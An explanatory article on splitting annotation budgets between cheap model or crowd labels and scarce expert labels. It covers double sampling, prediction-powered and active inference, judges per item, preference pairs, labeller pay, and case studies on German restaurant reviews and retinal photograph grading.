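# Dividing annotation work between many cheap labels and a few expert ones

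## What shallow and deep labels are, and why expert time is scarce

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled, such as a scan marked "tumour" or a review marked "positive". Labelling costs money, and few projects can pay an expert to do all of it. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) faced this limit in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, where they labelled sentences from German restaurant reviews by what each one praised or criticised: the food, the service, the ambience, the price or the restaurant in general. They had 2,154 training sentences from an earlier project and the means to relabel 1,000 of them, drawn at random. Their only expert labeller was a doctoral student who knew the task. The student reviewed the earlier project's labels, accepting 1,333, changing 92 and removing 10. Crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks through an online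 platform), university students and a language model labelled the same sentences from scratch.

Annotation is the work of attaching such labels to data, and an item is whatever receives a label, such as a sentence, an image or a chatbot's answer. A shallow label is a quick, cheap judgement on an item, made by a crowd worker, a non-specialist or a model. A deep label is one that costs more because it is more detailed, a better-qualified person made it, or several people agreed on it. A project's cheap layer is the large set of items with shallow labels, and its expert layer is the small set with deep labels. The annotation budget is the money or hours available for both layers.

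### Three meanings of depth

One way to make a label deeper is to record more detail about each item. For the sentence "The soup was wonderful, but the waiter ignored us," a shallow label records a positive opinion of the food and a negative one of the service. A deeper label also marks the words those opinions are about, "soup" and "waiter". The Regensburg researchers had crowd workers do both versions. On the shallow version, the workers' agreement with one another was 79, on a scale where 100 means that two people marked exactly the same things. Agreement fell to 32 when they also had to mark the phrases. Some marked too much text, and others split one phrase into single words.

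A project can also keep the question the same and ask someone better qualified. A radiologist's answer to "Does this X-ray show a fracture?" is more reliable than an untrained person's. Or the project can add more judges of the same kind, for example by having three crowd workers label a sentence and taking the majority answer. When experts disagree, they usually discuss the case or pass it to a senior colleague, which is called adjudication.

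A label can easily have one of these kinds of depth without the others. In the German study, each crowd label came from three judges, most of them with little or no experience. Each expert label came from a single experienced judge, so nobody could measure how often a second expert would have disagreed. Only the 924 test sentences had every kind of depth. Two experienced annotators independently labelled them phrase by phrase, discussed their differences after every batch of about 185, and rewrote the guidelines when the same disputes recurred. Their agreement on phrases started at 63 and ended at 77, which suggests the task is hard even for experienced annotators.

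The language model in the study, Google's fairly small Gemma 3 27B, labelled each sentence five times, and the majority label was used. Agreement between the runs was 90 on the phrase task, far higher than agreement between the human experts. But five runs of one model are hardly independent, since they share the same systematic errors. Systems trained on these labels did no better overall than systems trained on the students' labels.

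The researchers trained several models on each version of the labels and scored them against the test sentences, on the same 0-to-100 scale. With the short labels, expert and crowd annotation gave similar results. A small Llama model reached 86.4 after training on expert labels and 85.6 on crowd labels, and significance tests showed no systematic effect. With phrases included, the same model scored 71.5 on expert labels and 65.5 on crowd labels. Expert annotation therefore helped mainly when the labels were more detailed. Some of those six points may come from shared conventions, because the expert had helped to curate the original dataset and followed the researchers' updated guidelines, which covered details such as where a phrase begins and ends.

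### What a deep set is for

Deep labels are most obviously useful as training data, as with the 1,000 expert sentences. They can also test the cheap labels. An expert relabels items that already have cheap labels, and the disagreements show how often the cheap labels are wrong and in what way. In the German study, the crowd workers and students marked noticeably fewer opinions than the expert on the phrase task, especially about ambience and price. A team that learns this early can change its instructions before paying for the remaining labels.

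Deep labels can also be examples for other annotators, whether people or models. Donhauser and colleagues put 50 labelled sentences into Gemma's prompt and had it do the phrase task without further training. It scored 63.4 with examples from the expert set and 58.6 with examples from the crowd. It scored higher still, at 65.6, with examples it had labelled itself, probably because the same model then produced both the examples and the answers. Deep labels can also form the reference standard, the labels that everyone treats as correct when measuring anything else, as the 924 test sentences did here.

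These uses compete for the same items. A sentence used in training or in a prompt cannot also be in the reference standard, because the model has already been given its answer. The best way to pick items also depends on the use. A reference standard should resemble the data that the finished system will process, so a random draw suits it. For correcting a training set, it is better to send the expert the items whose labels are most likely to be wrong. How many items to label deeply is a separate calculation that depends on what each label costs and how often the cheap one is wrong.

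### Preference pairs and reward models

For chatbots, the item is often a pair of answers to the same prompt, and a judge says which is better. The prompt, the answers and the verdict together make a preference pair. Developers like this format because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to give one of them a mark out of ten. They train a reward model on many such pairs. This model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher for answers that judges would tend to prefer. Developers then use that number to train a chatbot or to choose the best of several drafts.

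The pairs contain verdicts but no scores, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the answers, and r(x,a) is the reward model's score for answer a. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, their difference is 0 and the probability is one half. The probability approaches 1 as a's score rises further above b's.

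Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. Answer a warns about bleeding, and answer b says there is nothing to worry about. The reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 1/(1 + 0.223) ≈ 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 in 100 judges would choose a. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

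During training, the reward model's penalty is −ln of the probability it gave to the recorded verdict. If the model gave a probability of 0.82 that a is better and the label agrees, the penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If a hurried annotator clicked b, it is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70. The correction to the score difference is proportional to the probability the model gave to the other verdict, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. One wrong click on a pair that the model had right therefore shifts the scores about as much as four or five correct clicks shift them the other way, which is a good reason to check preference labels.

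A preference label can be deep in each of the senses above. The judge might write down why b is dangerous, the judge might be a pharmacist, or ten pharmacists might vote. If eight of the ten choose a, the split gives information about the probability in the formula that a single click could not.

### What an hour of labelling costs in 2026

Published pay figures come mostly from job adverts, and the figure that gets repeated is usually the top of the range. In October 2026 that figure was $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, which PYMNTS took from a Bloomberg report on what recruiters advertise. OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026), a listing for this kind of work, gives the range as $140 to $400. Nobody has confirmed that Bloomberg's reporters saw this listing, but if they did, the $400 they reported is the top of its range.

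Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* takes pay rates for doctors and lawyers from adverts by Mercor, a company that places professionals with AI laboratories to train and test models. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) repeats rates from Outlier, a platform of the data company Scale AI. Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale, published those rates in an essay for Rest of World. Outlier AI's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026) advertises directly to radiologists. For generalists, Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* compiles listings from job sites, but Mercor wants to recruit its readers. Mercor's front page gives the average pay of its own contractors.

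| Who | US dollars an hour | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, at Mercor | 110–250 | advertised range | Dagens PS |
| Doctors in the US, at Outlier | up to 180 | advertised maximum | Infobae |
| Radiologists, at Outlier | up to 120 | advertised maximum | Outlier AI |
| Lawyers, at Mercor | 60–150 | advertised range | Dagens PS |
| Mercor's contractors, all fields | 90 | company's stated average, November 2026 | Mercor |
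| AI trainers of every kind | 31 | average, early 2026 | Mercor |
| Simple labelling | 12–25 | typical range, early 2026 | Mercor |
| Tagalog speakers in the Philippines, at Outlier | up to 7.50 | advertised maximum | Infobae |

Mercor's published averages do not show what a doctor typically earns, because none of them separates doctors from linguists. Mercor claimed on its site an average of $86 in January, as Fortune (2026) reported, then $111 in September and $90 in November, and the wording of the claim changed over that time. Accounts of actual earnings are rarer. An Italian lawyer quoted by Dagens PS said that his legal assignments start at about $80 an hour. Báo Mới's *Lo ngại làn sóng bác sĩ, luật sư tham gia huấn luyện* describes two American mothers who do this work, a generalist who adds a few hundred dollars a week to her family's income and a radiologist who earns about as much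 in an hour.

Expert time is expensive, and labelling also has to compete with the expert's own profession. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the average American radiologist's salary at $571,000 in 2025, or roughly $285 an hour over a 2,000-hour working year. That is more than twice Outlier's top offer to radiologists. Experts who sign up tend to work part-time. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) mentions a children's hospital doctor in San Francisco who spends ten hours a week on the work. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a little over $4 million a day. That is about $133 each a day, or an hour and a half of work at the company's stated average hourly rate.

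Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that the laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as he can supply. His figure may be too high, since he sells that work, but Donhauser and colleagues also ran short of expert time in Regensburg, far from Silicon Valley's pay rates. They therefore never had an expert do the short version of their task, and instead derived those labels from the phrase labels by deleting the phrases.

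### Model, crowd or expert

The cost of labelling an item depends on the hourly rate and how long the item takes. The German study paid its crowd workers £9 an hour and spent about £828 including platform fees, or £0.41 for each sentence with three labels. (These figures are consistent only if the £828 covers both versions of the task, 2,000 sentences in all.) Thirty workers labelled 200 sentences each, so they took at most 55 seconds per sentence on average. At that pace, one label from a $90-an-hour professional would cost about $1.40. A legal memo that takes the same professional ten minutes to judge would cost $15 to label, and a thousand of them would cost $15,000.

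A language model can label sentences for much less than crowd workers. Donhauser and colleagues estimate that labelling a sentence with a model on their own hardware costs at most $0.0025, assuming 10,000 tokens (the word-pieces in which models read and write) at up to $0.25 per million. Their estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro is about $0.36, close to the price of crowd workers. At these rates, labelling a thousand sentences would cost at most $2.50 on their own hardware and about $360 with GPT-5.2 Pro.

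The cheap version worked fairly well. On the phrase task, all four systems the researchers tested did better with Gemma's labels than with the crowd's, by margins ranging from under one point to more than nine. Expert labels still gave the best results on that task in three of the four systems. On the short task, the crowd's labels did better than Gemma's in three of four cases, by less than a point. Language models have probably seen many restaurant reviews, so results could differ on harder or less familiar material.

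Projects that once chose between crowd workers and experts can now use a model for most items, and hiring a crowd has become the choice that needs justifying. Often the model labels everything first, and the project then decides which items need a person and which of those need an expert. Several methods decide this item by item, using signs that the model is uncertain. The people hired may also use AI to do the work. Donhauser and colleagues could not rule out that some of their students and crowd workers had asked a language model for help. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman quoted in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* said that the company had caught some of them doing so.

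## Calculating how many items to label deeply

The calculation is simplest when a team wants a single number from its labels, such as the share of a medical chatbot's answers that contain an error. A doctor could check 100 random answers and report the share with errors. If the true share is about half, her estimate will have a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of 5 percentage points. For the same money, the team can get a more accurate estimate by having a language model check many more answers and using the doctor's labels to correct the model's.

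Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling, or double sampling. Jerzy Neyman published a theory of it in 1938, and Cochran gives it a chapter in *Sampling Techniques* (1977). In 1970, Tenenbein applied it to yes/no labels from a fallible classifier and an exact one, and worked out the best size for each sample, according to *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

Suppose the model labels 1,176 answers and marks 46% of them as wrong. The doctor then checks a random sample of 88 of the 1,176. The model had marked 44 of these 88, or 50%, so by chance her sample has a higher share of marked answers than the whole set. She finds errors in 41 of the 44 marked answers and 5 of the 44 unmarked ones, for a total of 46, or 52.3% of her sample. Applying her two error rates to the whole set gives a corrected estimate of 0.46 × 41/44 + 0.54 × 5/44 = 0.490, or 49.0% wrong answers.

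The general form of this correction is the regression estimate:

ȳ + b(x̄′ − x̄)

Here ȳ is the average expert label in the small sample, x̄ is the average cheap label in the same sample, and x̄′ is the average cheap label in the large sample. The slope b is the change in the average expert label when the cheap label goes up by one. In the example, b is 41/44 − 5/44 = 0.82, and 52.3 + 0.82 × (46 − 50) again comes to 49.0.

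### The best split

The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. For double sampling with large random samples it is approximately:

V = S²(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²S²/n′

There are n′ cheap labels and n expert labels. S² is the variance of the expert labels across items, and ρ is the correlation between the cheap and expert labels, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the cheap label predicts the expert label perfectly). The cheap labels account for a share ρ² of the variance in the expert labels, and the large sample measures that share. Only the expert can measure the rest, so the rest is divided by the smaller number n.

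The total cost is:

C = cn + c′n′

An expert label costs c and a cheap one costs c′. Every item the expert labels also has a cheap label, so the n′ items with cheap labels include the n items with expert labels.

At the best split, one more dollar lowers the variance by the same amount in either layer. Spent on expert labels, it lowers the variance by S²(1 − ρ²)/(cn²), and spent on cheap labels, by ρ²S²/(c′n′²). Setting these equal gives the best ratio:

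n/n′ = √[((1 − ρ²)/ρ²) × (c′/c)]

Suppose that an expert label costs 100, a cheap label costs 1, the correlation between them is 0.8 and the budget is 10,000. The optimal ratio of expert to cheap labels is √(0.36/0.64 × 0.01) = 0.075, or 75 expert labels for every 1,000 cheap ones. Each cheap label and its share of the expert labels cost 1 + 7.5 = 8.5, so the budget covers n′ = 10,000/8.5 ≈ 1,176 cheap labels and n ≈ 88 expert ones. The variance is 0.36S²/88 + 0.64S²/1,176 ≈ 0.0046S², compared with 0.0100S² if the whole budget goes to 100 expert labels. For the chatbot, where S² is 0.25, the standard error is 3.4 points with both kinds of label and 5 points with expert labels alone.

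The cheap layer takes less than an eighth of the money in this plan. Its share of the budget stays small at every correlation, but the benefit varies a great deal:

| Correlation | Cheap labels | Expert labels | Variance | Expert labels needed for the same variance without a cheap layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,711 | 83 | 0.0028 S² | 362 |
| 0.8 | 1,176 | 88 | 0.0046 S² | 216 |
| 0.5 | 546 | 95 | 0.0084 S² | 119 |
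| 0.2 | 200 | 98 | 0.0100 S² | 100 |

A high correlation is harder to reach than a high accuracy. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of the answers that contain an error and 90% of those that don't. If half of the answers contain an error, the correlation between the model's labels and the doctor's is 0.8. If only 5% do, the correlation is 0.5, because among 1,000 answers the model finds 45 of the 50 errors but also raises 95 false alarms. Rare problems are often the ones a team most wants to count, and a cheap label with high accuracy helps least with those.

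### When the cheap layer is not worth buying

At the best split the variance is S²(√((1 − ρ²)c) + ρ√c′)²/C, and *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) derives a minimum of the same form for a related problem. Expert labels alone give S²c/C. The cheap layer pays for itself only if the first figure is smaller, which works out as:

ρ > 2√(cc′)/(c + c′)

If an expert label costs 100 times as much as a cheap one, the correlation must exceed 0.20. The threshold rises to 0.57 when the expert label costs 10 times as much, and to 0.80 when it costs 4 times as much.

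At current prices, when a professional charges $1.40 to label a sentence, a $0.0025 label from a model on a team's own hardware is worth buying if its correlation with the expert label is above about 0.08. A GPT-5.2 Pro label costs $0.36, so its correlation would have to exceed 0.81. An expensive model can therefore be a bad purchase even if its labels are fairly good. Such a model makes more sense when the expert label is the $15 legal memo.

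A team rarely knows the correlation before it starts, so it usually runs a pilot. The expert labels a small random batch, and the team uses the results to calculate how to split the remaining budget. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* uses a two-stage design of this kind. The pilot takes expert time, which comparisons between methods sometimes leave out.

*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) counts every label against the budget. It estimates a dollar total for research from a pool of 651 short administrative texts, which AI systems had read and people could review. A classic design's typical error was 1.73 times that of a two-phase design with 100 reviews, and 2.03 times with 200. Having no pilot to start from still raised the two-phase design's error, to about 1.6 times a reference figure at 100 reviews but only 1.2 times at 200. Having to learn during the project therefore hurts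 small projects most.

### Checking some items more often than others

So far the expert's items have been a plain random draw. A team can often do better by dividing the items into groups, called strata, and sampling some groups more heavily. Neyman's name is attached to the rule for this, and his paper *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934) deals with sampling from strata. In the version that Cochran proves, which allows for differences in cost, the best number of items from stratum h is proportional to:

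W_h S_h/√c_h

W_h is the stratum's share of all items, S_h is the standard deviation within it, and c_h is the cost of measuring one of its items. Larger and more varied strata get more of the sample. The sampling rate falls with the square root of the cost per item, so if two strata are equally varied, the one whose items cost four times as much is sampled at half the rate.

Cochran's textbook illustrates uneven sampling by estimating the total 1930 population of 64 American cities, about 19.6 million, from a sample of 24. A simple random sample has a standard error of about 2.4 million. Sampling the 16 largest cities and the other 48 separately but at the same rate, with 6 large cities and 18 smaller ones, reduces it to 1.4 million. Taking 12 from each group reduces it to 1.0 million. The Neyman rule also gives almost exactly 12 and 12, because the large cities vary much more in size.

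The strata can come from the model's confidence in its own labels. Suppose a model has labelled 11,000 answers, 10,000 with high confidence and 1,000 with low confidence, and that 1% of the high-confidence labels and half of the low-confidence ones are wrong. A team wants to estimate the model's overall error rate from 300 expert labels. The standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5, so the team should divide the expert labels between the two strata in the ratio 10,000 × 0.1 to 1,000 × 0.5, which gives 200 and 100. The standard error is then about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a simple random sample.

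Two thirds of the expert's time still goes to the model's high-confidence answers, even though its low-confidence answers are fifty times as likely to be wrong. There are ten times as many high-confidence answers, so a small mistake about their error rate has a large effect on the total.

The expert can expect to find 2 errors among the 200 sure answers and 50 among the 100 unsure ones. Dividing 52 by 300 gives an error rate of 17.3%, but the true rate is 5.5% (600 in 11,000). The raw figure is about three times the true rate because the team deliberately oversampled unsure answers. A larger sample chosen in the same way would be just as biased.

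The remedy is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each checked item once for every item it represents. The expert checked one in 50 of the sure answers and one in 10 of the unsure ones, so each error she found counts as 50 in the first group and 10 in the second. The total is 2 × 50 + 50 × 10 = 600, which is correct. A team can only do this if it recorded each item's probability of selection and gave every item some chance of being picked. If the expert had checked only unsure answers, no weighting could have recovered the 100 errors among the sure ones.

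### Prediction-powered inference

Double sampling was designed for averages and totals. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for combining a small set of trusted labels with a machine-learning model's predictions. The method also works for quantiles and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals (ranges that contain the true value with a stated probability) are valid no matter how the model works, and better predictions make them narrower.

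For an average, the method looks much like the regression estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes it as follows, with slightly different symbols:

estimate = λ × (average prediction on items without expert labels) + average of (y − λf) on items with them

Here y is the expert's label and f is the model's prediction for the same item. The number λ sets how much the predictions count. At λ = 0 the estimate is the average of the expert's labels, and at λ = 1 the predictions count in full. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the model is biased. If the model's predictions are too high on average, they are also too high on the expert's items, and the second term subtracts the excess.

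A poor choice of λ can still waste the expert's work. When 5% of answers contain errors and the model is right 90% of the time, the expert labels have a variance of 0.048. At λ = 1, the expert has to measure y − f, which has a variance of 0.092, so the estimate is about half as precise as one from the expert labels alone. At a λ of about 0.32, the variance of y − λf is only 0.036. When cheap labels are plentiful, the best λ is the slope b from double sampling, which a team can estimate from the expert's items.

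*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) applies this framework to any pair of weak and strong raters, including a small model and a large one. In its experiments, whether combining the two is worthwhile depends on how wrong the weak rater is overall, how much the strong rater's labels vary, and how unevenly the weak rater's errors are spread across items. The spread of errors matters because a team can target its expert labels only if the weak rater is noticeably less reliable on some items than on others.

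### Active statistical inference

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine the predictions with uneven sampling. Each item gets its own probability of going to the expert, and the estimate of the average is:

(1/n′) × Σ [f_i + (y_i − f_i) × ξ_i/π_i]

The sum runs over all n′ items. For item i, f_i is the model's prediction, y_i is the expert's label, and π_i is the probability of asking the expert. ξ_i is 1 if the expert labelled the item and 0 if not, so the correction is zero for items the expert didn't label. Dividing the correction by π_i is inverse-probability weighting. If every item has the same π_i, the formula becomes prediction-powered inference with λ = 1.

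The variance is smallest when π_i is proportional to the model's root-mean-square error on items like i. This error isn't known in advance, so for numerical labels Zrnic and Candès train a second model on past data to predict its size. For yes/no labels they use the first model's stated probability, so an item rated 50–50 is the most likely to go to the expert.

That last rule departs from their theory, in which the chance of sending an item to the expert is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. For a yes/no prediction, that square root is 0.5 when the chance of being wrong is 25%, and 0.1 when the chance is 1%. Under the theory, the riskier item would therefore go to the expert five times as often, but under a rule based on the stated probabilities it would go 25 times as often.

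Overconfidence makes this more dangerous. If a model is nearly certain about an item, the expert might have a one in 1,000 chance of seeing it. If she does see it and the model's label is wrong, that error counts as 1,000. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing their rule with uniform sampling, which gives every item a reasonable minimum chance of being selected. Without past data to tune the mixture, they use half of each.

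They tested active inference on data whose true labels were already known. Using a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 American election, they estimated how many people approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging, with a model that predicted each person's answer from traits such as age, education and party. For Biden, active inference needed over 85% fewer answers than a plain random survey of the same precision, but only about 25% fewer than prediction-powered inference with random sampling. Most of the saving therefore came from good predictions, and choosing whom to ask added a little. That choice mattered more when estimating the link between age and income in Californian census data, where it saved over 60% of the labels that random sampling needed.

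These savings don't count the labels used to train the model, which Zrnic and Candès took from the other half of each dataset. They also ran the election survey with a model trained on only 10 answers. Active sampling with this model could do worse than random sampling because the model predicted its own mistakes poorly. Retraining it after every 100 new answers solved the problem, and the method then needed about 30% fewer answers than random sampling for Biden and 35% fewer for Trump. A team that starts with no labelled data can expect savings closer to these.

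### More items or more judges

With K judges on each of N items, the budget is NK judgements. The variance of a simple average is B/N + J/(NK), where B is the variance between items and J is the variance between judges looking at the same item. With NK fixed, the second term does not change and the first shrinks as N grows, so one judge per item is best. If B and J are both 0.1, then 1,000 items with one judge each give a variance of 0.0002, and 100 items with ten judges each give 0.0011.

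The answer changes if items are expensive. For example, writing a good exam question might cost nine times as much as having one person answer it. The best K is then √(9 × J/B), which is three judges when J and B are equal. The answer also changes if the team wants to know how opinion divides on each item, because that requires more than one judge.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for tests that compare two AI models. They fitted a simulator to real datasets with several human labels per item, then generated answers from two artificial models, one deliberately made worse. They varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 judgements and the number of judges per item from 1 to 500, and looked for the smallest budget at which the difference between the models was statistically significant.

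They scored the models in four ways, two of which show the contrast best. Accuracy is how often a model's answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation is the distance between the distributions of model and human answers. If six of ten people call one comment toxic and nine of ten call another toxic, the most common answer is the same for both, so accuracy doesn't reflect the difference in agreement, but total variation does.

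| Dataset | Accuracy: smallest budget | Judges per item | Total variation: smallest budget | Judges per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, judged in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, changes of job | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

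When accuracy was the metric, one or two judges per item worked best in four of the five datasets. Too many judges per item could make the worse model come out ahead. In one set of simulations based on the toxic comments, with 2,500 judgements in total, the better model came out ahead 86% of the time with 2,500 comments and one judge each, 65% with 250 comments and ten judges each, and 23% with ten comments and 250 judges each.

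In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five judges per item is often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. Their advice makes sense for total variation, but their own accuracy results mostly favour one judge.

The plans with many judges also contain very few items. A thousand judgements at 120 per comment cover about eight comments, and 250 judgements at 240 per tweet cover one. That can work in a simulator, where every item comes from the same fitted distribution, but a real test of one tweet would miss almost everything people write about jobs. The real job tweets had only five judges each, so the figures for 40 or 240 judges depend heavily on the fitted distribution. Pandita and colleagues did not check their plans against newly collected labels, which they say their lab could not afford.

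Other studies of repeated evaluations also disagree about how many ratings to collect per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that as many as 100 judgements per item can make a comparison more reproducible at a fixed budget. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents. That study had only three ratings per item, so it could not test large panels. Labelling more items is the safer choice for a team that wants to know which model is right more often. A large panel is worth paying for when the team wants to measure disagreement among raters.

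### Estimates and training sets

All these formulas make an estimate more precise without correcting the individual labels. In the first example, the doctor's 88 labels brought the estimated share of bad answers close to the truth, but the other 1,088 answers still have the model's labels, and about one in ten of those is wrong. A team that needs each label to be right has to decide which items go to an expert, and some routing methods come with a guarantee on the remaining error rate.

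The best plan can be quite different when the labels will be used to train a model rather than to estimate a quantity, because the training set is then judged by how well the model performs. Random errors in cheap labels may largely cancel out over thousands of examples, but if the labeller always misses a certain kind of mistake, the trained model will probably learn to miss it too. A few dozen expert checks can be enough to subtract this bias from an estimate, but ordinary training has no built-in way to correct it. Zrnic and Candès point out that their rules for choosing items differ from those of active learning, in which a partly trained model picks the examples it will learn from next, because they want a good estimate and active learning aims for a good predictor.

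*Predicting data value before collection* (2025) formulates the budget problem directly for training, as a choice of how to divide the money between a good, expensive source and a cheaper, poorer one, and how much weight to give each. The aim is to minimise excess risk, which is the trained model's expected loss on the target data beyond that of the best model of its kind. The correlation between cheap and expert labels is not enough to calculate excess risk, which also depends on what is being trained and how the two sources differ. In practice, researchers usually find the best split by trying several and testing the resulting models.

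## Retinal photographs: routine grades for most images, specialist consensus for a few

Comparing trained models only works if the test labels are good enough to tell the models apart. A team at Google used its most expensive labels for this when it built a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017, *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*) trained the system on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary grades. They used another 5,695, graded by a panel of retina specialists, to choose the system's settings and measure its performance.

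Doctors grade the disease in five steps: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, when fragile new blood vessels grow. The earliest sign is a microaneurysm, a tiny blood-vessel bulge that looks like a red dot. A small haemorrhage looks much the same, but it can raise the grade from mild to moderate, the level at which screening programmes usually refer a patient to an eye doctor. Graders often disagree. In earlier studies, their agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.65 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

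### The cheap grades and the expert ones

| Set | Images | Who graded them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,665,151 | screening-network graders, ophthalmologists and senior trainees | fitting the model |
| Tuning | 3,737 | three retina specialists, by consensus | choosing settings |
| Validation | 1,958 | three retina specialists, by consensus | measuring performance |

The tuning set is 0.22% of the size of the training set, and the two expert sets together are 0.34%. Having three specialists read every training image would have taken about 5 million readings before any discussion, compared with about 17,000 for the two expert sets.

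Most of the shallow labels came from EyePACS, an American network that screens for the disease remotely. Its graders give each eye one grade based on three photographs. Krause and colleagues copied that grade onto all three, although a lesion in one photograph might lie outside the frame of another. Ophthalmologists and final-year trainees had also graded part of the set image by image. The model learned to predict the two kinds of grade separately, so the researchers could use both without treating them as equivalent.

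The validation images came from patients photographed at EyePACS clinics between May and October 2015, none of whom appeared in the other sets. Sayres and Krause (2018) write in *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models*, a post on Google's research blog, that the team "carefully selected" the tuning images, but they don't give the criteria. The specialists graded both sets specifically for this project.

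### How the specialists reached a consensus

Each of the three specialists first graded every image alone. If all three gave the same grade, that grade stood. They then went back to the images on which they had differed, partly in their own time and partly in live sessions, and discussed each one until they all agreed.

Some of the disagreements were about the grading rules. Specialists identified macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, by looking for fatty deposits near the centre. Some counted deposits up to two disc diameters away (the optic disc is where the nerve leaves the eye), but the protocol's limit was one. The panel settled on one for the validation set. The tuning set had used two, so the researchers tuned the model to a wider definition of macular oedema than the one they tested it on. In the test, the model missed 4 cases and raised 97 false alarms, and the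 wider definition may explain some of the false alarms.

The severity scale also left some questions open, such as whether a photograph with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe. Many of the specialists' early disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions. All three said afterwards that they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice.

Discussion changed few grades, mostly to more severe ones. Of the 1,813 validation images clear enough to grade, the consensus differed from the specialists' majority vote on 113, or 6%. It was more severe on 97 of these and less severe on 16. The consensus graded 210 images as moderate or worse, and the majority vote had graded 25 of them below moderate, including 22 as healthy. Of the 125 images the consensus graded as mild, the majority vote had graded 58 as healthy.

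Three ophthalmologists who were not on the panel graded the same images. The table gives each grader's sensitivity (the share of images with moderate or worse disease that the grader caught) and specificity (the share of the other images that the grader correctly cleared), both measured against the consensus:

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One ophthalmologist | 75–76% | 98–99% |
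| One retina specialist | 74–82% | 99% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 84% | 98% |
| Majority of three specialists | 88% | 99% |

Two of the three specialists, working alone, were no more sensitive than the ophthalmologists. Adding graders helped both groups more than specialist qualification did, and discussion then found the 12% of cases that the specialists' vote had missed. The comparison also favours the specialists, because they had helped set the reference answers. Nobody tested how well three ophthalmologists would have done if they had also discussed the cases.

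A retina specialist later reviewed the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' majority differed from the consensus and recorded a likely reason for each. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 69 (36%). Another 39 (20%) involved artefacts such as dust on the lens, and in 33 of these the ophthalmologists had graded too severely, apparently mistaking the artefact for disease. In 30 cases (16%), the majority and the consensus differed on whether a dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

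Voting can't fix some errors caused by artefacts. The same speck of dust can appear in many photographs and fool several graders in the same way, so their majority vote is wrong. In a discussion, one person who recognises the speck can correct the others.

### What the small expert set did

Training adjusts the millions of numbers inside a model, but people or a search program must choose other settings, such as the size of the input image, the design of the network and the size of each training step. Krause and colleagues trained models with different settings on the routine grades and compared them on the tuning set. They also used that set to choose the cut-offs that turn the model's scores into grades. They did not train on any of the specialists' grades and left that experiment for later work.

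A small set is enough to choose between models because estimating which of two is better takes far fewer labels than training either to recognise a haemorrhage.

Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For moderate or worse disease the results were:

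| Reference standard | Original model | Original model, larger images | Full new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists' majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Specialists' consensus | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The AUC, measured against the consensus, rose by 0.044. In the journal version, it started from 0.934, according to Review Education Group's *Clinical acumen boosts AI accuracy*. Enlarging the images from 299 to 779 pixels a side accounts for 0.018 of the gain. At the old size, a microaneurysm could be smaller than a single pixel.

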